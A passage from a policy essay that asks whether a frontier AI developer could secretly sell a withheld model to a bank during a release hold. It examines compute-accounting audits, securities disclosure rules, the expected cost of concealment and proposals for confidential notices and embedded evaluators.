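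The fourth option is a limit on total risk, which third-party assessors would estimate and enforce. Companies might have to keep the risk of an existential catastrophe below 1% a month. Only this option would count C's use of M against D. C's banking work would probably add very little risk, though the assessors might worry more about a copy of M in C's server room. They would need to know about C to judge. According to Lifland and colleagues, the assessors would also need to be able to tell which interactions use AI to automate AI research. They could not do this by reading C's requests if D kept none.

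ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* considers a future in which US developers keep building models but test them for longer before public release. It concludes that this "isn't pacing", because capabilities would keep growing at the same speed inside the companies. A delay of six extra months could still affect competition, because Chinese rivals would have to wait about six months longer for new models to learn from. Private access for hundreds of customers might change that, though access for one bank hardly would.

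Whether such a delay covered C would depend on its wording, as with D's release hold. Of the schemes considered here, only a delay that applied to all third parties would clearly prohibit D from supplying a model it had lawfully trained.

The table sorts the schemes by what they restrict.

| What the scheme restricts | Example | D's supply of M to C |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The pauses of summer 2026 | Outside the scheme |
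| Capability of new models | A common perplexity limit | Outside if M is within the limit; if not, D broke it by training M |
| Research computing | A cap on internal research and development | Outside the cap |
| Shares of computing | At least 70% for customers | Permitted, and counted in D's favour |
| Models used for AI research | A nine-month lag | Outside, unless C does AI research and the rule covers customers |
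| Total risk | At most 1% a month | Permitted but counted |
| Public release | Longer testing before release | Outside, if "public" has its ordinary meaning |
| All external use | A hold that covers any third party | Prohibited |

### Following C through the computing accounts

Most of these rules need a reliable account of what a developer's chips are doing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) gives the most detailed design, in which a company would log its work, classify it, publish the totals and have an auditor check them. Dean and Larsen also worked on the AI Futures proposals.

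The process starts with a database of all the computing the company uses, measured in chip-hours. Each entry is research and development, external inference, internal inference or monitoring. When C uses M, D would record the use as external inference, along with C's account key, the type of chip, the time, the model, the number of tokens and whether D uses any of the results in training. D would also keep the transcript, unless C had zero data retention.

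Without a transcript, the auditor would have to rely on the account details, the contract and the pattern of use to confirm what the work was. Dean and Larsen treat classifying such work as a separate problem.

D would then convert its different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, which can change C's share. Suppose C's 2,000 chips are new and each counts as three H100s, while D's other 498,000 chips count as 1.5 each on average. C would use 6,000 of about 753,000 units, or 0.8%, double its share of the chips. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the conversion ratios so that readers can check for such effects.

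Next, D would use AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort its work into capabilities and non-capabilities. The definition of capabilities work is deliberately broad and covers anything that helps make AI more capable, even if it also improves safety. C's use would normally count as serving customers, a separate category. But if D trained its next model on M's answers to C, the computing used to produce those answers would count toward capabilities. D would also estimate how many of its chips were idle.

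In Dean and Larsen's example of a company without pacing, capabilities research takes 66% of computing, including 2% for customer work that feeds back into training. Ordinary customer service takes another 19%. Under pacing, capabilities research falls to 20% and customer service rises to 51%. The figures are illustrative, but they show how much the scheme depends on customer demand to use the chips no longer needed for research.

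The company would publish its totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random with probability proportional to the computing each used. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by including the disclosure in the frontier AI framework that California's SB 53 requires. D would then risk a penalty for publishing false figures, though the penalty would be small relative to its revenue. Dean and Larsen want companies to later report the figures in financial disclosures or under a regulation with more serious penalties.

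The same logs could help an auditor enforce a deployment lag. Entries for internal inference would name the model and link to any AI research jobs it had started. If M appeared in those entries six months into a nine-month lag, the auditor would have evidence of a breach. C's entries would not link to research jobs, because they would not be internal.

### What the 6% error covers

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding limit would give companies a strong reason to misstate their accounts. Executives could manipulate weak accounts by lying, or staff could conspire to do so without telling them. Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at around 6% even under that pressure.

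The 6% is an estimate of how far a company's account of its computing could be from the truth under a scheme that nobody has yet tried on this scale. It does not mean that an auditor would find 94% of private customers, or that there is a 6% chance of missing any particular one.

An error of 6% of D's total computing would be 30,000 chips, 15 times what C uses. If the error were instead 6% of the capabilities category, and that category took 20% of D's computing, it would be 6,000 chips, three times what C uses. In either case, D could leave C out entirely and remain within the error. This might be acceptable for pacing, since a scheme that cuts capabilities research from 66% to 20% can tolerate an error of a few points. The auditor would have little reason to look for C, which uses only 0.4% of D's computing.

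Even an accurate disclosure would not reveal C to the public. C's 0.4% could be lost in rounding, and the public total is not broken down by model. If C replaced a customer that used the same number of chips to run last year's public model, the disclosure would not change.

The random sample of projects would probably not help, because it seems to be meant for research that a company claims has no effect on capabilities. If regulators extended it to all of D's work, C would have about an 11% chance of appearing in a sample of 30, and about a 79% chance of appearing at least once in the 13 fortnightly reports of a six-month hold. A description of the project could still leave out C's name, but anyone who read that a bank was using an unreleased model would know to ask about it.

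The database behind the disclosure would be much more useful than the totals, because an auditor could search it for every account that had used M during the hold and find C in minutes. But an auditor asked only to check the percentages would not need to run that search. If M ran on C's own machines, the database might not include C's use, since it covers only the computing that the developer uses.

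### The dispute over monitoring deployment

The practical case for restricting training and internal use is that M can help D build a more capable model only if D uses it for that purpose. According to figures in The Next Web's report, OpenAI's agents did less work than its research staff before June, but by mid-August they did 3.1 workdays for every day the staff worked. Agents at C would instead be working on the bank's business. The chips that serve C are also unavailable for training, so from this point of view a large private contract slows D down a little.

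The same reasoning explains why a monitor might care more about where inference happens than about how much there is. Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effects of growing inference depend crucially on whether developers use it to serve people outside the company or to help train new models internally. On this view, a monitor with limited staff should leave C alone and look at what D's researchers are doing with M. These priorities are reasonable if the danger is a rapid series of ever more capable models, but they give less protection against harm that a customer could do with an existing model.

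However, private customers help fund the race. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* says that AI revenue "enables and incentivizes greater spending". Sales also help investors decide whether to put in more money. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that they will fund larger training runs in steps, judging the returns from released products before they invest more. Stock market investors could not respond to a secret contract, but D might show it in confidence to a lender or a private investor.

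Private sales could also weaken developers' promises to one another. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, argues that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win customers, investors and researchers. A developer that sold M privately while holding it back from the public would avoid some of these losses. Rivals that suspected this would have less reason to hold back their own models. However, some income from M might make it easier for a developer to accept a long hold and continue it until the safety work was finished.

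The effect of C's payments depends on what the scheme restricts. Under a public-release hold with no limit on research, D could immediately spend C's $75 million on its next model, and the sale would speed up the race during the pause. Under a strict limit on capabilities research, D could not spend the money on more of that research until the limit ended. It could still order chips and hire staff in advance, so the sale would mostly affect what happened after the pause. C's payments are small for a company with 500,000 chips, but 50 similar contracts would bring in $3.75 billion over six months and use a fifth of those chips.

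A monitor who already has to check internal use could find customers like C with the same system. In Dean and Larsen's design, entries for both internal and external inference name the model, so one search for M would return both D's own uses of it and the bank's account key.

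## What company accounts show about the revenue motive

C's $150 million a year would leave a trace in D's financial accounts as well as in its computing logs. A company that sells shares to the public in the US has to publish its accounts and describe how much it depends on large customers. Anthropic did both in the autumn of 2026, before its first public share sale. But a contract the size of C's would be too small to stand out in figures like Anthropic's. It would also be a small reward for the risk D took by hiding it, unless the penalty were small too.

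### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, on 26 October. The form includes a prospectus, which describes the company to investors. Anthropic had sent the SEC a confidential draft on 1 June, and the public version still had blanks for third-quarter revenue, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). Anthropic filled most of the blanks in an amendment on 2 November.

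Anthropic's revenue from July to September was $16.96 billion, up 47% on the previous quarter, but it made an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation programme. On 10 November, Anthropic (2026) announced an expected IPO price of $70 to $78 a share. It priced the shares at $83 eight days later, according to a source cited in *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (The Business Times, 2026).

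The table combines figures from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) and ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). The computing cost for 2025 comes from a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

| | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
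|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.59 billion | $33.24 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.06 billion | $1.26 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure costs | $7.3 billion | $18.8 billion |
| Largest customers | Two at 12% of revenue each | None above 10%; the five largest about 25% together |
| Sales through cloud partners | 47% | 48% |

Anthropic did not name the two customers that each provided about $550 million, or 12%, of its 2025 revenue. The company then grew so fast that another $550 million from one of them in the first nine months of 2026 would have been only 1.7% of revenue for that period. The five largest customers of 2026 spent a combined $8.3 billion or so.

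C would be a large customer but far from the largest. In the year to September, about 250 customers each brought Anthropic at least $10 million, more than 1,900 brought at least $1 million and more than 11,900 brought at least $100,000. Sacra, a private research firm, estimates that those 11,900 provided 74% of revenue and about 40 million smaller customers provided the rest.

A sudden rise in C's spending might not look odd either. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that for every $100 a group of customers spent the year before, the same group now spent roughly $900 (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026). A bank whose yearly bill rose from $17 million to $150 million would only have roughly matched the average increase.

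Cloud companies know more about these customers than investors do. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google handled about $2.16 billion of Anthropic's 2025 sales through their marketplaces and kept roughly $351 million (16%) in fees. They collect customers' payments and can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms. D could keep C's name and price from them by selling to C directly, as Anthropic does for about half of its revenue.

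### When a customer's name can stay out

Under Topic 280 of the US accounting standards, a public company must disclose when an outside customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, how much that customer paid and which business segments made the sales. It does not have to name the customer. Anthropic's two unnamed customers at 12% are a normal result of this rule.

C could not avoid the threshold by splitting the contract among its subsidiaries, because companies that D knows to be under common control count as one customer. But C's payments would be far below the threshold anyway. For Anthropic, the threshold was $459 million in 2025 and $3.3 billion for the first nine months of 2026. If D had yearly revenue of $60 billion, C would have to pay $6 billion, 40 times the contract's actual price, before D had to mention C even anonymously.

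Until 2020, the SEC's Regulation S-K, which sets out what a prospectus or annual report must contain, required a company to name any customer that provided at least 10% of revenue if losing it would seriously harm the business. The SEC replaced this with a general duty to describe dependence on certain customers, including governments, where investors need that information to understand the business. A company may still have to name a customer if leaving the name out would make the filing misleading. Anthropic described its dependence by reporting percentages and warning investors that some large customers could spend less or leave.

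Regulation S-K also requires companies to file copies of certain contracts, but usually not those made in the ordinary course of business, however confidential they are. The main exception is a contract on which the business substantially depends, such as one to sell most of its products to a single buyer. C provides 0.25% of D's revenue, so D would not have to file its contract with C. If it did, it could redact terms that were both immaterial to investors and of a kind it normally keeps private. It would have to mark each redaction, and SEC staff could ask for the full text.

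These rules protect investors, so they measure importance mostly in money. A monitor would care whether C had a withheld model, so a $1 million contract for M could matter more to her than a $1 billion contract for last year's model.

### The government's share

Published accounts of the filing do not give the share of Anthropic's revenue that comes from governments. The 10% rule provides a rough ceiling for US federal purchases because it treats the whole federal government as one customer. If Anthropic applied that definition, federal agencies bought at most $3.3 billion directly in the first nine months of 2026. That ceiling might not cover purchases through other companies.

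The actual figure was probably much lower. Even if the Department of War had paid the full $200 million of its contract in those nine months, that would have been only 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue. Securities rules let a company leave details out of a public filing, and they forbid it to include classified information.

### What a payment does not reveal

Anthropic's accounts don't divide revenue by model, so they can't show which model a customer uses or whether any deal involved a withheld one. Nothing in the figures suggests that one did. In 2025, about $3.8 billion of its revenue came from usage-based payments and $789 million from subscriptions. C's payments for M would be in the first category, along with payments for every public model.

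A financial auditor sees the contracts behind these totals, but mainly checks whether the company has really earned the revenue. C's contract would pass because it would be signed, D would have delivered the service, and C would have paid. Auditors also concentrate on errors large enough to affect investors. By a common rule of thumb, that means errors of at least 0.5% to 1% of revenue, which for D would be $300 million to $600 million. The auditor might still pick C's contract in a sample, but would have no reason to ask whether M was under a release hold.

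D might not publish accounts. OpenAI is still private, though The Business Times reports that investors expect it to list as early as 2027. A developer inside a much larger company would be even harder to examine, because the 10% threshold would apply to the whole group's revenue.

Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that it verifies customers differently depending on the route they use to reach its models, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Even a complete list of paying accounts may therefore be less reliable for some routes than for others.

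### When hiding a deal would pay

Suppose a binding rule forbids D to supply M to C, and D has to decide whether to do it secretly. Let G be D's net gain from the deal, p the probability that someone detects and proves the breach, and F the penalty. On average D expects to pay p × F, so hiding the deal pays if:

G > p × F

The break-even probability is G / F. If the real chance of detection is lower than that, D comes out ahead on average.

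All the inputs are assumptions. The contract runs for one year at $150 million. Serving C costs D $50 million, or $25,000 for each of the 2,000 chips, so G is $100 million. D's turnover is $60 billion, between Anthropic's revenue of about $35 billion in the year to September and its annualised rate of $81 billion at the end of October. F is the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover, or $1.8 billion.

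The break-even probability is then $100 million / $1.8 billion, or about 5.6%. D would gain on average from hiding the deal if its chance of being caught were lower than that. If the chance were 1%, the expected fine would be $18 million, and D would gain $82 million on average.

With a maximum penalty of $1 million, as in California for a single violation, no probability of detection is high enough to deter D, because it would make $99 million even if it were certain to be caught. A court could count several violations, but it would need to find 100 of them at the maximum penalty to cancel D's gain. If D had to give up the $100 million and pay a $1 million penalty, the break-even probability would be G / (G + F), or 99%, so D could still expect to profit from hiding unless it were almost certain to be caught.

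The cost of serving C is the least certain input. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were 57% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the same share of C's price would be about $85 million. But Sacra notes that this ratio includes spending on things other than answering customers' requests, so it probably overstates the cost of serving a customer. The cost also depends on whether D has spare chips. If the release hold left some of them idle, serving C would cost little beyond electricity, because D would have to pay for the chips anyway. If D were short of chips and had to rent more at short notice, as Anthropic did that summer, C would be much less profitable.

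The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | G | F | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, maximum EU fine | $100 million | $1.8 billion | 5.6% |
| Only the six months of the hold count | $50 million | $1.8 billion | 2.8% |
| Serving C costs 57% of the price | $65 million | $1.8 billion | 3.6% |
| The fine is a tenth of the maximum | $100 million | $180 million | 56% |
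| Maximum penalty of $1 million | $100 million | $1 million | None; hiding always pays |

The size of a percentage fine also depends on which year's turnover is used. The EU's AI Act uses the preceding financial year, which matters for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Three per cent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue is $138 million, so with a maximum fine based on that year, a $100 million gain would break even at a 73% chance of detection. Three per cent of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone is about $1 billion, which would lower the break-even chance to 10%. For a developer with turnover below about $3.3 billion, a 3% fine would be less than $100 million and could not outweigh a gain of that size.

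The maximum fine might also have to cover many deals at once. Fifty contracts like C's would bring D $5 billion a year in net gains. If each had an independent 1% chance of being discovered, the chance that at least one would be discovered is about 39%. An official who found one could then find the rest, but if D faced a single $1.8 billion fine for all of them, its expected penalty would be about $710 million.

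Small changes in the chance of detection could matter a good deal under the larger fine. If D had 250 customers above $10 million, as Anthropic does, an auditor who examined 14 of them at random each year would have a 5.6% chance of picking C. That would reach the break-even point if D gave her a complete list and she checked which model each customer had.

### If D only has to report the deal

The laws that already cover D's contract require D to report something about M but don't forbid D from supplying it. D could therefore earn the $100 million openly, so hiding the supply would only spare it the losses that reporting would cause.

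Suppose C would pay 10% more, or $15 million a year, for a deployment that nobody reported. With the EU's maximum fine, the break-even probability would fall to about 0.8%. With a $1 million penalty, no probability would be high enough to break even, because the penalty is only a fifteenth of the extra income. If C would cancel the contract rather than accept a report, the gain from hiding would rise back to the full $100 million.

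C would be less likely to cancel over a confidential report to an official than over a public one. A confidential report would therefore give officials the information and also reduce D's gain from hiding it.

### Reputation

D could lose sales as well as pay fines. If news of the deal reduced D's other sales by 1% for a year, D would lose $600 million in revenue, or $400 million in profit at the same margin as on C's contract. Adding that lost profit to a $1 million fine would lower the break-even probability to about 25%. In this example, customers' reactions would deter D far more than the American penalties would.

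Investors could react even more strongly. According to The National Law Review, Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion. If D had that valuation, a 0.1% fall in its share price would cost shareholders $1.5 billion, 15 times the gain from C.

Customers might not leave, though. When the automation company Zapier polled 500 US executives, 47% said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off service, ITPro reports. Companies this dependent can't change supplier quickly. Many business customers also care deeply about confidentiality. The prospectus discusses the objections to Fable's data retention rules, and thezvi lists those rules among several possible reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter. Keeping C's secret too well would be a different fault from retaining customers' data, and it might even reassure a few customers.

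Investors have accepted safety risks that Anthropic disclosed. Its prospectus has 93 pages of risk factors, including the possibility of catastrophic harm from AI, yet the shares sold above the expected price range. Investors would probably judge a company more harshly for a risk it had hidden, but there is no comparable case to test this.

Competitors also bear some of the damage a developer does to the industry's reputation. Anthropic warned that a serious safety incident involving any company's frontier model could lead to public backlash and new regulation that would harm Anthropic's business, as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. D would keep all the profit from C's contract, but its competitors would share the damage from a scandal. Developers therefore have reason to want rules that bind their competitors, even if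 each would prefer some freedom for itself.

### Liability and leaks

If someone used C's copy of M to cause serious harm, the victims might sue D for far more than C paid. But D would face much of that risk whether the deployment was secret or announced. The risk gives D a reason to be careful about supplying C at all, but it discourages secrecy only to the extent that a court would treat D more harshly for concealing the deal.

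A false statement to investors is more closely tied to secrecy. If D wrote in a prospectus that no customer had M, shareholders could sue the company and the people who signed it. D might reply that a contract worth 0.25% of revenue was immaterial, but under SEC staff guidance from 1999, a small misstatement can be material if it conceals an unlawful transaction. D would face less legal risk if it had made no claim about M.

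A few dozen insiders could be enough to raise the chance of a report above 5.6%, the break-even point under the EU's maximum fine. Suppose each person who knew about the deal had an independent 0.1% chance of reporting it in a year. With 58 such people, the chance that at least one did would be just over 5.6%. D's engineers, sales staff and lawyers, together with C's managers and the users of M, could easily number more than 58. With 20 people, the chance would be about 2%, so a small deployment could stay below the break-even point. The 0.1% is invented, and people who strongly objected to the deal would be much more likely to report it.

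Anthropic's preparations for its share sale show that secrecy can fail. Reuters published figures from the confidential draft prospectus in late September, about four weeks before the public filing. However, many more people read a draft prospectus than would read a contract with one customer. Anthropic's prospectus lists 22 underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, on its cover page, and each needs staff and lawyers to read it.

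### The income D would put at risk

D would make far more from releasing M to everyone than from selling it to C. C would pay $150 million, which is less than a day's revenue for D at its turnover of $60 billion a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October alone, as much as 67 contracts like C's would add.

If a public release of M would raise D's revenue by 10%, each day of delay would cost D about $16 million in revenue. Ending the hold five days early would bring in as much as serving C for the entire six months, so D's managers would do better to finish the safety work faster or persuade whoever imposed the hold to shorten it. If officials discovered a secret deal and extended the hold by three months, D would lose about $1.5 billion in revenue.

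The loss would matter to D only if discovery was likely enough. D can't earn income from the public during the hold, so C's payments are extra money. A developer that expected to keep a model from the public permanently, as some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing in November, would have no public launch to lose, and private sales would be its only direct income from the model.

A developer with plenty of money also has less reason to take the risk. Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of September, so it had little need for $75 million from a bank. But it had also signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Much of this spending is fixed, while revenue depends on how much customers use the models. If a long release hold slowed sales, a developer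 with similar commitments and less cash could come under much more pressure and might sign 50 contracts like C's.

D may also gain more from using M internally than from selling access to it. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If D believed the same about itself, it might value M's help to its researchers far more than C's $100 million. But C needs only 0.4% of D's chips, so D could easily serve C and still use M internally.

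### Promises to forgo income

Developers say they will sometimes put safety ahead of revenue, and their conduct provides some evidence of this. The Indian Express reports that, according to the prospectus, Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its work affects and a stated public purpose. They could lawfully turn down C's contract because supplying M was too dangerous, and shareholders would struggle to argue that they should have taken the money.

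The structure allows that choice but doesn't require it. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects a majority of the directors, but the founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. thezvi adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, perhaps because the company wants to look as normal as possible to investors. In his reading, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too.

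These promises may become more expensive to keep. Rijo reports that the November amendment added a warning about Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic's internal estimates suggested that it might "imminently" meet the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, which could trigger extra safety rules. If those rules delayed a release, Anthropic would lose income from the public while still paying for computing.

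A developer that delays a model's public release can still earn money by selling access privately. Mythos 5 has stayed off the general market since June, and Anthropic has presumably lost sales, but approved organisations can still use the model. A developer's willingness to lose revenue by delaying a public release is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse to sell access to a private customer such as a bank.

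## Disclosure rules that could make private deployments visible

Existing laws would make D report M, but they would seldom reveal that C has it. Five kinds of rule could fill that gap. They could require D to list the deployment in a public register, require D to notify a regulator in confidence, let auditors or embedded evaluators read D's contracts, require the cloud host or C to file a report, or require D to publish totals without naming anyone. The table shows how each rule would apply to D's supply of M to C during the release hold.

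| Design | Who reports what, and when | Who could check it | What it would reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public register | D lists M, C and the start date before C gets access | Anyone, including staff at D and C | D, M and C, to everyone | Deals D leaves out; what C does with M |
| Confidential notice | D sends a regulator M's version, C's details, the scale and the safeguards when access begins | Inspectors, from account records and key logs | D, M and C, to officials | Deals D leaves out, unless inspectors search for them |
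| Access to contracts | D opens its contracts and account records to an auditor or evaluator, yearly or on demand | The auditor, by matching contracts to records of model use | D, M and C, to the auditor | Deals made after the audit; copies of M missing from D's records |
| Reports by hosts or customers | The host reports large blocks of chips, and C reports its supplier, perhaps quarterly | The regulator, by comparing them with D's notice | D and C, but perhaps not M | Use on D's own machines; a version C can't identify |
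| Published totals | D publishes the number of outside customers for unreleased models each quarter | An auditor, by recounting | That D has such customers | C's name, M's version and how C uses it |

### What embedded evaluators may see

The third design would need the smallest change in practice, because developers have already started giving outsiders access. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls on every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the alignment of its models and training processes. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees.

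That description doesn't mention customer contracts, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes a passage in which evaluators also check whether a company follows its stated deployment practices. What they examined would then depend on what D claimed. An evaluator would have to look through customer accounts to check a claim that no outsider had M, but could use D's website to confirm the narrower claim that M was not on general sale.

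Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for its competitors. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) settled some of the terms on 15 October by announcing employee-like access for METR. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

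Whether METR could find a customer like C depends on what "customer data" means, which the press accounts don't define. METR might still see that a bank had an account for an unreleased model if the term means only prompts, outputs and files. If it also covers names and contracts, METR could spend a year inside Anthropic without learning about C. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on alignment, except about the excluded subjects, so a salesperson who mentioned C to the team might be breaking the rules.

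METR might also be unable to publish what it found. It doesn't need Anthropic's approval to publish, but Anthropic can require redactions on grounds that include customer data, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publicly disagree with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment, but its first assessments concentrate on models in training and internal use. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out the company's case for mandatory federal rules on testing, independent assessment and incident reporting. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, also wants developers to notify any organisation whose protected systems their models break into during development or testing, but he does not propose that developers report which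 customers they supply.

Evaluation specialists have also concentrated on technical access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. They sorted evaluators' access into six types, ranging from sending a model queries to inspecting its internals, its training data and the computers it runs on. None of the six is access to contracts, which makes sense if the aim is to find out what a model can do, because an evaluator can test M for dangerous capabilities without knowing that C exists.

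### The November proposals and the White House Accord

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for legislation at the end of November: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing the frontier. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) adds that developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, and that the government could block models deemed unsafe. D would therefore have assessed M before C received it. The principles would give officials much information about M, but as summarised they include no duty to report who has M.

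At the same time, Anthropic itself delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost and a weak source, reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse. If "general release" is Anthropic's own wording, the pause would not by itself stop the company from supplying a new model to one customer. Nothing in the report suggests it has done so.

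Under a framework that Anthropic published in June, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents to a federal agency within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. If a developer published a report the day before giving a customer private access to a model, the customer could use the model for six months before the next report was due.

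The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives auditors a formal role, but that role does not include reviewing sales. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company is to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives both sets of reports. The external auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended. The accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that nobody can enforce the accord in court, although its measures could later become law.

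None of these arrangements expressly gives an outsider access to customer contracts. METR's access to Anthropic comes closest, but it excludes customer data, which might include contracts. The accord's signatories could close this gap without new legislation, because they have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They could ask each board committee to obtain a list of every outside organisation using an unreleased model, and ask the external auditor to check it.

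### Opening the contracts to an auditor

An auditor would need to read only parts of some contracts. D could use its account system to list every outside account that had used a model not on general sale. The auditor would then read the pages of those accounts' contracts that gave the model, the start date and the safeguards, and D could cover up the price. She would also check the list against D's billing records and key logs, in case D had left an account out.

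The auditor would need to be independent of D and of its customers. Anthropic's June framework proposes a system that would rate evaluators and assign them to developers, so that companies couldn't pick the most lenient. An auditor's other business could also create conflicts of interest. Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, helps companies in many industries deploy AI, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). If its staff could read customer contracts, they might learn which AI projects their competitors' clients were buying. Anthropic's announcement doesn't suggest that Accenture will have such access, but a rule that gave auditors access would need to bar firms with an interest in what the contracts contain.

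Trade secrets are the developers' main objection to wider access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a company may want to withhold, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this review, which was separate from the embedded evaluators' work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who argued that publishing the details could help other developers go faster but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

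McCandlish's argument is reasonable for research methods but hardly applies to C's identity. Knowing that a bank uses M wouldn't help a rival developer train a better model, though it would help the rival's salespeople target the bank. That is a reason to withhold C's name from the public, but not from an auditor.

Developers also worry that an auditor could leak what she reads, but evaluators already have ways to limit the damage. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes giving each non-public model a codename, such as "playful-panda", and creating separate code files that only people working on that evaluation can open. An auditor could give C a codename too. But evaluators are also targets. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

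### Confidential notice to a regulator

An auditor discovers a confidential customer only if she looks for one. A notice rule would require the developer to tell a regulator about each such customer when access begins and to report important changes afterwards. Failing to file would itself be a breach, even if supplying the model was otherwise lawful. The regulator would also need the power to inspect the developer's account records without warning, because otherwise it would know only what the developer chose to report.

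The GPT-5.6 preview came close to this arrangement, since the US government had the partners' details. Altman's objection to officials picking customers would apply too, because a government that knew about C could favour its friends or pressure D to drop a bank it disliked.

To reduce this danger, the rule could let D start serving C as soon as D files the form and challenge any safety veto in court. An official might still make an informal threat, as Lutnick's call to Altman showed, so the rule could also require officials to record any contact with D about a named customer. Someone with no interest in the outcome would have to read those records.

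Keeping the notice confidential would address most of the concern about customers' security, but the regulator's files would become a list of organisations with access to withheld models, which would be valuable to a thief. D could lower that risk by keeping C's name itself and giving the regulator only a code and a category, such as "bank", as long as the regulator could demand the name when it had a reason to. But the regulator might then not notice if one customer was buying unreleased models from three developers.

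### What arms-sale notices suggest

US arms export law is a precedent for disclosing private deals to an overseer before they go ahead. Under section 36 of the Arms Export Control Act, the president must notify Congress before the government offers large quantities of arms to a foreign buyer, or before it lets a company export them directly. The notice identifies the buyer, the equipment and the value.

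At the start of 2025, the thresholds for most countries were $14 million for major defence equipment and $50 million for other defence goods and services. For NATO members and five close partners, they were $25 million and $100 million. The thresholds are lower for major equipment because it has greater military importance. In April 2025, President Trump told officials to propose higher thresholds to Congress.

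Congress generally has 30 days to consider a proposed sale, or 15 if the buyer is one of those close allies. By custom, the State Department also consults the leaders of the two foreign affairs committees privately beforehand, and any of them can ask it to hold the sale. Most of a formal notice is public, but officials may put some details in a classified annex if publishing them would harm national security. An AI notice could be divided the same way, with a public statement that a bank had an unreleased model and a confidential annex naming C.

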